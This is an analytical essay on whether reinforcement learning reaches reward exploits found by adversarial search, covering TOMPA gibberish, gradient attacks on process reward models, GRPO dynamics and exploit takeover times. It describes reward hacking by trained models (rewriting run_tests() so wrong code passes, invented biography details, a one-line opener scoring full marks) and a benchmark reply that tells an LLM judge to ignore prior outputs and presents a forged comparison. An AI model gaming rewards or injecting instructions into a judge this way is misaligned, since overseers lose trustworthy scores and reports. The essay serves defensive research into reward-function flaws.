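# Whether reinforcement learning can reach the reward exploits that adversarial search finds

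## The question, and the two ways of getting it wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, an automatic reward function does the scoring, because even a small training run produces tens of thousands of answers, too many to grade by hand. An exploit is an output, or a class of outputs, that the reward function scores highly even though it fails the intended task. When a model uses an exploit, researchers call it reward hacking. Researchers can also search for exploits before training starts. This search is called unconstrained when the high-scoring inputs it looks for need not resemble anything the model would write. It yields a list of flaws in the reward function, but the list alone does not show whether a given training run would ever reach them.

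Two cases show the gap. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a leading reward model score two replies to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The model gave GPT-5's reply +30.63. It gave +43.75 to a string of repeated programming terms, such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with prompts that name run_tests() as the function that judges each solution. Qwen3-4B learned to write its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one and let wrong code pass.

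Training did lead a model to overwrite the tests, though nobody had prompted or fine-tuned it towards that exploit. It is harder to judge whether ordinary training would find the gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found it with reinforcement learning, but they placed a fixed scramble of the vocabulary between their attacking model and the reward model, so even the attacker's ordinary sentences arrived as nonsense from the first step. Without that scramble, a model that starts out writing stories in English would have to stumble on the string by itself.

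### How a policy learns from its own outputs

Reward functions for language models mostly come in two forms. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's preferences between answers, and it returns a single number for any prompt and answer. A programmatic verifier is a program that checks something definite. Wong and colleagues' verifier gave 3.0 for code that passed every unit test (an automatic check of the code's behaviour on a known case) and 0.5 for code that compiled. In both forms, the score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that the designers care about. A reward model tends to fail on strings unlike any that people compared, because it must still return a number for them. A verifier tends to fail where its program relies on something the language model can change, such as the name of a function.

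The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The starting policy is the model before reinforcement learning begins. A rollout is one output that the current policy writes during training and the reward function scores.

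In on-policy reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from rollouts that it or a recent version of it generated. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a report on a language model for business software, describes the strict version, in which each batch of rollouts is used for one update and then replaced with a fresh batch. Large runs are often looser. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a "staleness" of 4, meaning that some text in a batch comes from a slightly older policy.

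The update rule that recurs in these experiments is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For one prompt the policy writes a group of G outputs, with rewards R₁ to R_G. Each output then gets an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

The update makes an output's tokens more probable if the output's advantage is positive and less probable if the advantage is negative, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities.

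Suppose that, under the coding rewards above, all 16 outputs in a group compile, but fifteen fail the tests and one overwrites them. The fifteen each get a reward of 0.5 and the other gets 3.5, so the mean is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73. The overwriting output gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so a single lucky rollout dominates what the policy learns from that prompt. If eight of the other fifteen had solved the problem, the exploit and each of the eight solutions would have got an advantage of only about +0.9. If no output overwrites the tests or solves the problem, all sixteen rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Such groups provide no training signal, and *Salesforce Koa* discards them.

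The formula uses only outputs in the group, so a string worth +43.75 has no effect on training until the policy generates it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) likewise states that the expected positive reinforcement of a single candidate token is proportional to its current probability. Rare candidates therefore get little reinforcement even if their reward would be high.

The probabilities of unsampled outputs still change during training. All outputs depend on the same network weights, so an update on one output shifts the probabilities of others, including exploits the policy has never sampled. These shifts can make an exploit more or less likely, but the exploit's own reward doesn't influence them until the policy samples it.

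Many runs also apply a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from the starting policy's and the policy comes to favour outputs that the starting policy would seldom have written. A coefficient, beta, sets the penalty's strength. Practice varies a lot. Wong and colleagues used a beta of 0.001, Zhang and colleagues set it to zero for their attack, and the *Salesforce Koa* run had no KL penalty.

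### Reachable by which run?

The evidence does not support sorting exploits into those that reinforcement learning can find and those that it can't. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. It describes a training recipe by its starting policy, its prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. With the starting policy held fixed, changing any of the other parts could shift the onset of hacking, which the paper defines as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. A higher rate of hacking before training did not always lead to an earlier onset. Runs under the same recipe also differed, because sampling is random.

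So an exploit is reachable if it is likely to become a regular behaviour of the policy under a stated training recipe. The definition includes "likely" because results vary between repeated runs. "Regular" needs a threshold, and researchers choose different ones. Deng and colleagues set it at half of all rollouts, and Wong and colleagues set it at more hacks than correct answers.

The recipe also determines how many chances the policy gets to find an exploit. If an exploit has probability p in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The coding runs of Wong and colleagues had 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each for 400 steps, or 102,400 rollouts. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear at least once in about 64% of such runs, and one with a probability of one in a million in about 10%. *MiMo-V2.6* describes batches of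 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so that run passed 102,400 rollouts early in its fifth step. This calculation assumes that p is constant, but p changes during training, and an exploit that appears once may not become a regular behaviour. Still, whether an exploit is too rare to matter depends partly on how many rollouts the run has.

A much weaker test would be whether the policy gives the exploit any probability at all, and almost everything passes it. A language model turns its raw scores for the next token into probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite output the generation rules permit therefore has positive probability, but many are so unlikely that no feasible amount of sampling would produce them. For example, if each token in a fifty-token string has a probability of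 one in 10,000 given the ones before it (a made-up number, but not extreme for gibberish), the whole string has a probability of 10 to the power of −200. Even a billion runs of 100,000 rollouts each will not produce it.

Wu and colleagues replace the weak test with a threshold. They call a question accessible to a model if the model's probability of producing some correct answer to it, under a stated sampling procedure, exceeds a chosen value. They wrote the definition for correct answers, but it works equally well for exploits. It adds up the probabilities of all the outputs that count, which matters because any particular program of two hundred tokens is also extremely improbable. Overwriting the tests is reachable because a great many programs do it. Wong and colleagues saw functions that simply returned, functions that printed the test values without checking them, and functions that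 checked only the examples in the problem statement. Each entry on a list of exploits should therefore stand for an exploit class, meaning all the outputs that trigger the same flaw, and its probability should be the sum of theirs. Summing also raises the probability of gibberish, but if 10 to the power of 50 such strings triggered the flaw, the total would still be only 10 to the power of −150, which is too low for sampling to reach.

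The sampling procedure can make the probability exactly zero. With top-p, the sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share and drops the rest. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that the dropped tokens then have zero probability in the rollouts, though its own experiments were run without this truncation. Wong and colleagues set the share to 0.95. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, so a token that was 1,000 times less probable than the most probable one becomes about 19,000 times less probable. An exploit that needs even one dropped token cannot occur in that training step's rollouts. But the kept set depends on the policy's probabilities, so a token dropped at step 10 may be kept at step 200.

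### Four outcomes

For each exploit, an analyst decides whether to flag it as a threat to the planned run, and the run either would reach it or wouldn't.

| | The run would reach it | The run would not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst flags it | Justified alarm | False positive |
| The analyst does not flag it | False negative | Justified dismissal |

A false positive is an exploit that the analyst treats as a threat to a training run that would never have reached it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes conditions in which such errors would be common. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, all of which a model could really use. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. If an analyst had flagged all 26 types for a short run without that instruction, most of the flags would probably have been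 false positives. The same list would have been much more accurate for a run with the instruction.

False positives create repair work, and they can make the urgent entries in a long list harder to find. They are also hard to count afterwards. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a "hack agent" that attacked the training environments before the run and uncovered many exploit paths that the team had not seen during training. The team closed them and repeated the exercise until the agent found no more. That was sensible, but it means nobody will know how many of those paths the policy would have found.

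A false negative is an exploit that the run does reach although nobody flagged it, and it can come about in two ways.

The search may have missed the exploit. Even after the agent found none, the Xiaomi team warned that the policy might discover new shortcuts as it changed, and kept auditing rollouts throughout training. The share with confirmed hacking stayed below 2%, which is reassuring, but that figure covers only what the auditors and an automatic grader caught, and the grader was also setting the reward for confirmed cases to zero. A search can also miss exploits because it looks for the wrong sort of thing. In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, the model learned to fill short biographies with invented dates and names because the reward function gave extra weight to detail. Those outputs read like ordinary biographies, so a search that tries strange text to get the highest possible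 score could easily miss them.

The analyst can also wrongly dismiss an exploit that was on the list, usually because it did not appear in samples from the starting policy. How much that absence proves depends on the number of samples. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) follows 3,795 problems for which a model produced no correct answer in eight attempts before training. During training, the model eventually solved about 65% of them. Eight attempts are too few to rule much out, since a policy that succeeds one time in twenty will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues sampled at least 1,024 attempts per question in their main comparisons. Of the 841 questions that the starting model never solved, one of the trained models solved 48, or about 6%. The two results concern different models and tasks, and correct answers instead of exploits, so the percentages don't transfer.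 Still, they suggest that absence from a handful of samples is almost no reason to dismiss an exploit, while absence from thousands is decent evidence with an error rate that the analyst still has to account for.

The two sources of false negatives need different remedies. An exploit that the analyst listed but wrongly dismissed needs a better probability estimate, while one that the analyst never listed can be caught only by extending the list.

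The checks on a list of exploits are ordered roughly by increasing effort. The analyst first looks at how the search worked and whether anything like ordinary model output could trigger the same flaws. Sampling from the starting policy then identifies exploits that are already common enough for training to find and reinforce. For exploits that never appear in the samples, the analyst estimates probabilities too small to measure by counting, then estimates how much harder the KL penalty makes those exploits to reach. These estimates describe only the starting policy, so the next check is whether gradual change during training could make an unlikely exploit more likely. The analyst can use past training runs to see how reliable such reasoning has been, and can catch errors by forecasting when exploits will begin and checking again during the run. All of these results inform the choice of which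 exploits to repair.

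## What unconstrained search finds in reward models

How a search generates its candidates largely determines how different its results are from anything a policy would write. Zhang and colleagues designed the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) to search beyond readable text, and it produced the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's story. TOMPA uses reinforcement learning, but its results don't prove that an ordinary training run would find the same gibberish.

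### How TOMPA works

In an ordinary run, software turns the policy's tokens into text and then splits that text into the reward model's own tokens, so both models handle the same words. TOMPA replaces this step with a fixed mapping, written Φ, from the attacker's tokens to the reward model's. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The attacking model, which starts as an ordinary chat model, writes eight replies to a prompt.
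2. Φ swaps the tokens of each reply for other tokens, which turns readable text into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish as a reply to the original prompt.
4. GRPO updates the attacker using those scores.

The attacker needs only the scores. It never sees the reward model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tried two mappings. The identity mapping keeps each token's number but looks it up in the other model's vocabulary. Token 5,000 stands for unrelated pieces of text in Qwen's and Llama's vocabularies, so a sensible Qwen reply becomes a jumble in Llama's. The random permutation shuffles the vocabulary once, before training.

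The training prompts were 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For the evaluation, the attacker wrote eight replies to each of 100 other prompts, and a reply counted as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's reply to the same prompt. Both target reward models came from Skywork. One is based on Llama-3.1-8B and ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and the other is based on Qwen3-8B.

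| | Llama reward model: mean score | Success rate | Qwen reward model: mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replies | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Random tokens score low, so these reward models do not simply favour strange text. TOMPA found particular patterns through training. Before the first update of the permutation run against the Llama reward model, the scrambled replies averaged −18.15, and nine of 800 (1.125%) succeeded. The shuffle stayed fixed after that, so the whole rise to +43.78 came from changes in what the attacker wrote.

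### What the climb implies for reachability

The permutation run shows that GRPO can climb from low-scoring to very high-scoring gibberish. The attacker probably did not need its nine early successes, because a reward model gives graded scores. A reply that scores −15 in a group where the others score about −19 gets a positive advantage, so GRPO reinforces it even though it scores far below a good answer.

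But the mapping put the attacker's samples among the gibberish in the first place. Under a permutation, each gibberish string y comes from exactly one string of the attacker's own tokens, Φ⁻¹(y). If π is the attacker's distribution over its own outputs, the probability that the reward model receives y is

P(y) = π(Φ⁻¹(y))

When y is the scramble of a fluent English reply, P(y) is the probability of that reply, and the attacker routinely produces such replies. A policy without the mapping would have to write y directly, which has the far smaller probability π(y).

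Zhang and colleagues did not train an ordinary policy without a mapping against these reward models. Their results therefore support the claim that the reward models have severe flaws, but don't show whether a standard run would eventually exploit them.

The scores give some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning would reach the high-scoring gibberish. GPT-5's answers average about +17 on the Llama reward model, random tokens about −3 and scrambled prose about −18. If an ordinary policy started to mix stray tokens into good answers, the mixed answers would probably score below the clean ones in the same group, and GRPO would make them rarer. The policy would have to pass through low-scoring text before it reached the gibberish. This is only a guess from three averages, with no scores for the text in between. There could still be a narrow route on which every small change raises the score.

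Distance alone would not keep a training run from reaching the exploits if there were such a route. The high-scoring permutation replies repeat strings such as "Enumeration", and because a permutation is one-to-one, the attacker model's own text must have become just as repetitive. GRPO moved the attacker that far from normal prose at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard.

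Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, so the identity mapping sent every token number beyond the end of Llama's list to the last entry on it. This is probably why the published example against the Llama reward model repeats one of Llama's reserved special tokens, which are placeholders that ordinary text doesn't contain. An analyst who finds such a string should convert it to plain text, pass it through the normal tokenizer and score it again. If the high score disappears, the exploit depends on the search's interface and no ordinary training run can use it.

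The identity-mapping replies also seem to need their full length to score highly. Zhang and colleagues cut them short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and pieces of 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, well below GPT-5's +17.48. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average jumped above +30. So a policy that happened to produce the first few hundred tokens of one of these replies would gain nothing from it.

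The truncation result only hints at how training would go, because a truncated reply is not a reply from earlier in training. The attacker had learned to score well at full length and was never trained to make its first 1,000 tokens work alone. If the run had limited replies to 1,000 tokens, GRPO might have found a different pattern that works at that length. During the real run, the attacker wrote whole replies whose contents changed from step to step, rather than extending one string piece by piece, and the truncation curve does not include scores for those earlier replies.

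### Searches that follow gradients

Anyone with a reward model's weights can compute a gradient, which estimates how changing each input token would affect the score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to attack process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and not just the final answer. It took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and searched for a single sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise all their scores. The search starts with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position. It adjusts these distributions by gradient for 1,000 rounds, while a growing penalty on uncertainty forces each one toward a single token.

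Adding 100 tokens to eight flawed solutions raised the mean score that a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model gave them from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens raised the mean score of eight solutions to the next year's problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The effect is large, though sixteen solutions is a small sample. Against the 7-billion-parameter version, the best attack raised the score only from 0.287 to 0.352. Tiwari and colleagues also optimized a single input vector that did not have to match any token. It raised the smaller model's score substantially, but no policy can output such a vector, so this exploit is not a threat to training.

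The successful tokens were mostly connecting words, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting. Policies write these constantly, but not a hundred in a row, so it isn't obvious whether fluent text could exploit the same weakness. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy with ordinary GRPO against the same Skywork model. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded about 4%. They then reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the mean score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's mean score was 0.246, so about 43% of the gain depended on style. The awkward string and the fluent wrong solutions probably both exploit a tendency to reward text that sounds like a proof, although the experiments don't test that link directly.

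A second reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gave the opposite result. It checks for wrong steps, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Gradient search failed to raise this score. The flawed solutions averaged 0.658 with nothing added and 0.437 with the best 100 tokens added. But GRPO training against this model raised the policy's reward to 1.0 within 100 steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. The policy's entire answer to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

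The search probably missed this exploit because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution. The wrong steps stayed in place and kept the minimum low, whereas the policy could leave out the solution altogether. Taking the failed search as evidence of safety would have been a serious false negative, because an empty opening sentence is about as easy to reach as an exploit can be. The search also ended with a lower score than adding nothing would have given, which suggests a weak search at least as much as a robust reward model.

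A fixed length restricts a search in a similar way. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first avoided the need to search by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For longer replies they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens one at a time but never adds or removes any.

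The highest-scoring strings GCG found were ungrammatical but on topic. For a prompt about the best thing ever, the top string scored +9.68 and began "Ultimate answer & undervalued", followed by praise of authentic love. Strings of programming terms scored lowest, at about −17, even though similar terms scored +43.75 in TOMPA's permutation run. The two searches attacked different reward models with different score scales. They also used strings of very different lengths, roughly 20 tokens for Christian and colleagues and up to 2,048 for TOMPA, whose own short pieces scored badly. So code-like gibberish is not a general weakness of reward models, and a search over short strings is weak evidence about long ones.

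Other searches begin with fluent text and change it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took answers that a benchmark lists as worse and edited them until a reward model scored them above the better answer. They compared several ways of proposing edits. On a reward model that they built from Llama-3.2-3B, simple typos and word shuffles succeeded for 93.3% of the answers, after an average of 98 editing steps. Gradient-guided token swaps succeeded for 95.3%, after 94 steps. Swaps proposed by a language model that fills in blanks with words that fit the context succeeded for 99.3%, after only 49 steps. (The averages count each failure as 512 steps, the maximum.)

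Gradient-guided edits did little better than typos here, and the most natural-looking edits worked best. This raises the worry that reinforcement learning could reach these exploits, because a policy is more likely to write words that fit their context than words chosen using a gradient. Still, 49 edits are a lot. Each drop of one nat in log-probability divides an output's probability by e. If each edit made the answer 5 nats less likely (an illustrative figure), 49 edits would lower its log-probability by 245 nats, making it about 10^106 times less likely. The search could still find such an answer because it scored up to 256 candidates after every edit and kept the best, whereas a policy gets no score until it has written the whole answer.

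### Replies that people build by hand

Some exploits need hardly any optimization. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges which of two replies to each of 805 instructions is better. Each of their "null models" gave the same reply to every instruction. Persuasive replies, such as one that declared itself accurate, relevant and complete, won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt won 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for length.

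This reply told the judge to ignore the outputs above it and then presented a forged comparison, in which the instruction was "Output nothing" and both models had returned empty text. GPT-4 treated the forgery as the real comparison and, since the two replies were identical, chose the one listed first. Zheng and colleagues then used random search to find a gibberish prefix for the reply, which raised the win rate to 86.5%. The prefix worked on the benchmark's instructions even though they had developed it on ten instructions from another dataset.

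The forged comparison depends on the exact layout of the judge's prompt. A policy in training usually sees only the user's request, so it would have to reproduce that layout without being shown it. But a public benchmark's layout may have appeared in the policy's pretraining data, so the policy is more likely to find this exploit when the judge's prompt is public than when it is private.

Other hand-built exploits are much closer to ordinary output. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding the word "Solution", or even a single colon, could earn high scores from language-model judges whatever the quality of the answer. They also cite an attack on model-based verifiers that used empty characters. Almost any policy writes "Solution" now and then, so the type of search doesn't determine how easily a policy can reach the exploits it finds. Reinforcement learning can also produce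 readable exploits, as in Adv-RM, which trains its attacker to exploit disagreements between reward models.

### What to record for each find

A bare list of strings and scores leaves out most of what an analyst needs later. Five entries for each find are enough to start with. For TOMPA's identity mapping against the Llama reward model, they would look like this:

| Entry | What the analyst can write down |
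|---|---|
| Score | Mean of +33.64, against +17.48 for GPT-5; the starting policy's own mean is still needed |
| Shortest working form | More than 1,792 tokens when cut from the end; other ways of shortening it are still to try |
| Exploit class | Long replies that repeat multilingual fragments and a reserved token; how far the class extends is unknown |
| Transfer across prompts | The trained attacker succeeds on new prompts; a single fixed string is still to test |
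| Log-probability | To be computed with the starting policy of the planned run |

An exploit's score should be compared with the scores of the starting policy's own answers to the same prompts, because GRPO compares each rollout with others in its group. Once the exploit is well ahead of those answers, a larger lead adds little to its advantage. If one output in a group of G beats the rest and the rest score the same, its advantage is √(G − 1), however large the gap. If the other seven outputs in a group of eight instead average +12 with a standard deviation of 2, an exploit worth +34 gets an advantage of about 2.56, and one worth +44 gets about 2.61. The extra ten points make almost no difference to what the policy learns, so ranking exploits by score is a poor guide to which are urgent.

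Length matters much more, because at 10 nats per token a 2,048-token string comes to about 20,000 nats and a five-token phrase to 50. The analyst can look for the shortest working form by deleting pieces from anywhere in the string, rescoring what is left and keeping each deletion that preserves the high score. Cutting only from the end, as in TOMPA's length test, can miss a short form in the middle.

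Defining the exploit class takes the most judgement. The analyst varies the output that the search found to see which features the high score depends on, for example by replacing odd tokens with common words or rearranging them. For TOMPA's outputs, long loops of ordinary words would be worth scoring, since language models sometimes produce repetitive text. The most probable members of a class contribute most of its total probability, so the analyst looks for the most natural output that still exploits the reward model, even if it scores much lower than the original.

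Reinforcement learning has more chances to find an exploit that transfers across prompts. A run that goes through 10,000 prompts ten times, with eight rollouts per prompt each time, produces 800,000 rollouts. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 per rollout would appear about 80 times if it worked on every prompt. If it worked on only one prompt, only 80 rollouts could produce it, and the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 0.8%. Testing the same string on prompts that the search did not use would measure how well it transfers. TOMPA's evaluation on new prompts does not measure this, because the attacker could write a new string for each one.

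The log-probability comes from running the find through the starting policy, π₀, and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

log π₀(y | x) = Σₜ log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Computing a string's log-probability takes one pass through the model and no sampling. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the best 133-token string from a gradient-guided search had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama 2-chat, or roughly −10 nats per token, which gives an idea of the size to expect. The analyst should use the planned run's own starting policy, prompt format and sampling settings, because top-p sampling can reduce the probability to zero. One string's probability is only a lower bound on that of its exploit class, which may include outputs that the policy writes far more often.

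## Exploits the starting policy already produces: discovery and growth

If the starting policy occasionally uses an exploit, the analyst can sample from the policy and count how often the exploit appears. That rate, p, affects whether the run will sample the exploit at all and how long the exploit then takes to spread.

### The chance that a run finds an exploit

The probability that N independent rollouts all avoid the exploit is (1 − p)^N, so

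P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation holds when p is small, and it depends only on Np, the expected number of hits. For a run of 50,000 rollouts:

| Probability per rollout | Expected hits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00005 | about 0.005% |

Here p is an average over the training prompts. An exploit with a rate of 1% on one prompt in a hundred is about as likely to turn up as one with a rate of 0.01% on every prompt. The first will probably spread sooner, though, because an exploit's growth depends on its rate on the prompts where it occurs.

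The rate of working exploits is often the product of two other rates. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G rollouts contains a success by a particular route as 1 − (1 − qμ)^G, where q is the probability of taking the route and μ is the probability of succeeding on it. Suppose a policy tries to replace the test function in 1% of its rollouts, but only 10% of those attempts run without an error. Then qμ is 0.001, and a group of 16 contains a working exploit about 1.6% of the time. An audit that counted only working exploits would miss nine-tenths of the attempts, which matter because a policy that is learning to code may soon make fewer errors.

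Both rates can also fall. The same paper follows a model as it learns Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At step 50, the model's correct answers covered 54% of the workable types of opening operation, but by step 275 they covered 25%. If training narrows a policy in this way, an exploit that the run misses early may become harder to find later.

### What an audit can rule out

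If an analyst samples the starting policy n times and sees no hits, the usual 95% upper limit on the exploit's rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. An exploit with rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of producing no hits, and this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand samples without a hit are therefore still consistent with a rate of 0.0003, at which the expected number of hits in 50,000 rollouts is 15.

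The limit on expected hits is 3N/n, so even an audit with as many samples as the run has rollouts cannot rule out three expected hits. At that rate, the run would have a 95% chance of finding the exploit. To lower the limit to 0.05, the analyst would need sixty times as many samples as the run has rollouts, or three million in this example.

However, the limit is a worst case, not an estimate. Ten thousand samples without a hit are compatible with a rate of 0.0003 or 10⁻¹⁵⁰. To tell these apart, the analyst needs a method such as importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples rare outputs and then corrects for the oversampling.

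### How much one hit changes the policy

Once a rollout has used the exploit, the size of the push depends on the rest of its group. Suppose one rollout scores R and the other G − 1 all score r, and let d be the difference, R − r. The mean is r + d/G, so the hit lies d(G − 1)/G above it. The standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. GRPO divides the first by the second, and d cancels:

A = [d(G − 1)/G] / [d√(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1)

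For G = 16, a single success gets an advantage of 3.87. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) when a share s of the group succeeds. Setting s to 1/G gives the value above. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long reasoning tasks, analyses a version that uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and so lowers the advantage to (G − 1)/√G, or 3.75.

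An extreme adversarial score therefore doesn't make this update reinforce an exploit more strongly, but some variants of GRPO subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, does this by default in its training library. A lone hit that leads the rest of its group of G samples by d points then gets an advantage of d(G − 1)/G, which is about 24 for a 26-point lead and 0.09 for a lead of a tenth of a point. With such an update and a reward model whose scores have no upper limit, an extreme score could have a large effect, but only after the policy had sampled the exploit.

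The formula from *When Right Meets Wrong* also suggests that exploits of a verifier will grow most on prompts that are too hard for the policy to solve honestly. A verifier usually gives a working exploit the same full marks as a correct solution. If the policy solves a prompt every time, all the rewards are equal and the exploit gets no advantage, but if the policy never solves it honestly, a lone exploit gets the full advantage of 3.87.

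### From occasional hits to a takeover

The takeover time is how long training takes to raise the probability of the exploit, p, from its starting value, p₀, to one half. How quickly this time grows as p₀ gets smaller depends on the update rule. The derivation below assumes an idealized policy with only two behaviours, the exploit with probability p and an ordinary answer with probability 1 − p. Each behaviour has its own logit, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability, and the exploit's reward is higher by Δ. Training follows the exact expected gradient in very small steps, without clipping, a KL penalty or influence from other prompts.

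Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the rule for the plain gradient: each behaviour's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The exploit's advantage is (1 − p)Δ and the ordinary answer's is −pΔ. The gap between the two logits, which equals the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore grows at a rate of 2Δp(1 − p). Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts this into the growth of p itself:

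dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

While p is small, the right-hand side is close to 2Δp², and the takeover time is about 1/(2Δp₀). A rare exploit grows slowly both because the policy seldom samples it and because a given rise in its logit adds little to p.

Normalizing the rewards divides them by their standard deviation, which in large groups is Δ√(p(1 − p)). The log-odds then grow at 2√(p(1 − p)), so the takeover time is about 1/√p₀, which again does not depend on Δ. The natural gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, weakens the dependence on p₀ further. The log-odds grow at the constant rate Δ, so the takeover time is about ln(1/p₀)/Δ.

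| Update | Takeover time grows as | If p₀ falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | If p₀ falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1/p₀ | 100 times longer | 10,000 times longer |
| Normalized rewards, large groups | 1/√p₀ | 10 times longer | 100 times longer |
| Natural gradient | ln(1/p₀) | 2 times longer | 3 times longer |

The middle row applies only when groups contain several hits, which is unlikely for a rare exploit. When Gp is well below one, most groups contain no hit and have no effect on the exploit. A fraction of about Gp contain exactly one hit, which receives an advantage of √(G − 1). Averaged over all groups, the log-odds grow at about 2p√(G − 1), so the takeover time again scales as 1/p₀. Normalization only replaces Δ with √(G − 1). With groups of 16, an exploit would follow the 1/p₀ law until it appeared in roughly one rollout in 16.

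Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, find a similar pattern without assuming a policy with two behaviours. If J is the success rate on one prompt, each step changes the log-odds of success in proportion to J(1 − J) when the update only subtracts the mean, and to √(J(1 − J)) when it also normalizes. The 1/p₀ and 1/√p₀ laws follow if everything else stays roughly constant, but in a real network the difference between the gradients of successes and failures changes during training.

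The logarithmic law is the most alarming because it makes an exploit's initial rarity almost irrelevant. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive equations that include this law as a special case, for an update that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. But their derivation assumes unlimited rollouts, and they point out that at a success rate of ρ, getting a useful signal takes about 1/ρ rollouts. If time is measured in rollouts instead of updates, the logarithmic case becomes 1/ρ₀ again.

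These smooth curves don't describe the stage when hits arrive one at a time. Suppose the update after a hit multiplies the exploit's probability by m. If the probability was one in a million before the hit, the next 50,000 rollouts will contain 0.05m hits on average, so m must be about 20 before a first hit is likely to lead to a second. An analyst can measure m by writing the exploit into one group by hand, running a single update and recomputing the exploit's probability.

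A third behaviour can slow the takeover far more than any of these laws suggest. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) simulates a policy with three behaviours, whose rewards Mei and Osband give as 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. These can represent an exploit, decent answers and poor answers. When the policy began with 5% exploit, 1% decent answers and 94% poor answers, it came close to using only the exploit within 100 iterations. When it began with 1% exploit and 5% decent answers, it needed more than 7,000. That is more than 70 times as many iterations, whereas a 1/p₀ law would have predicted five times as many.

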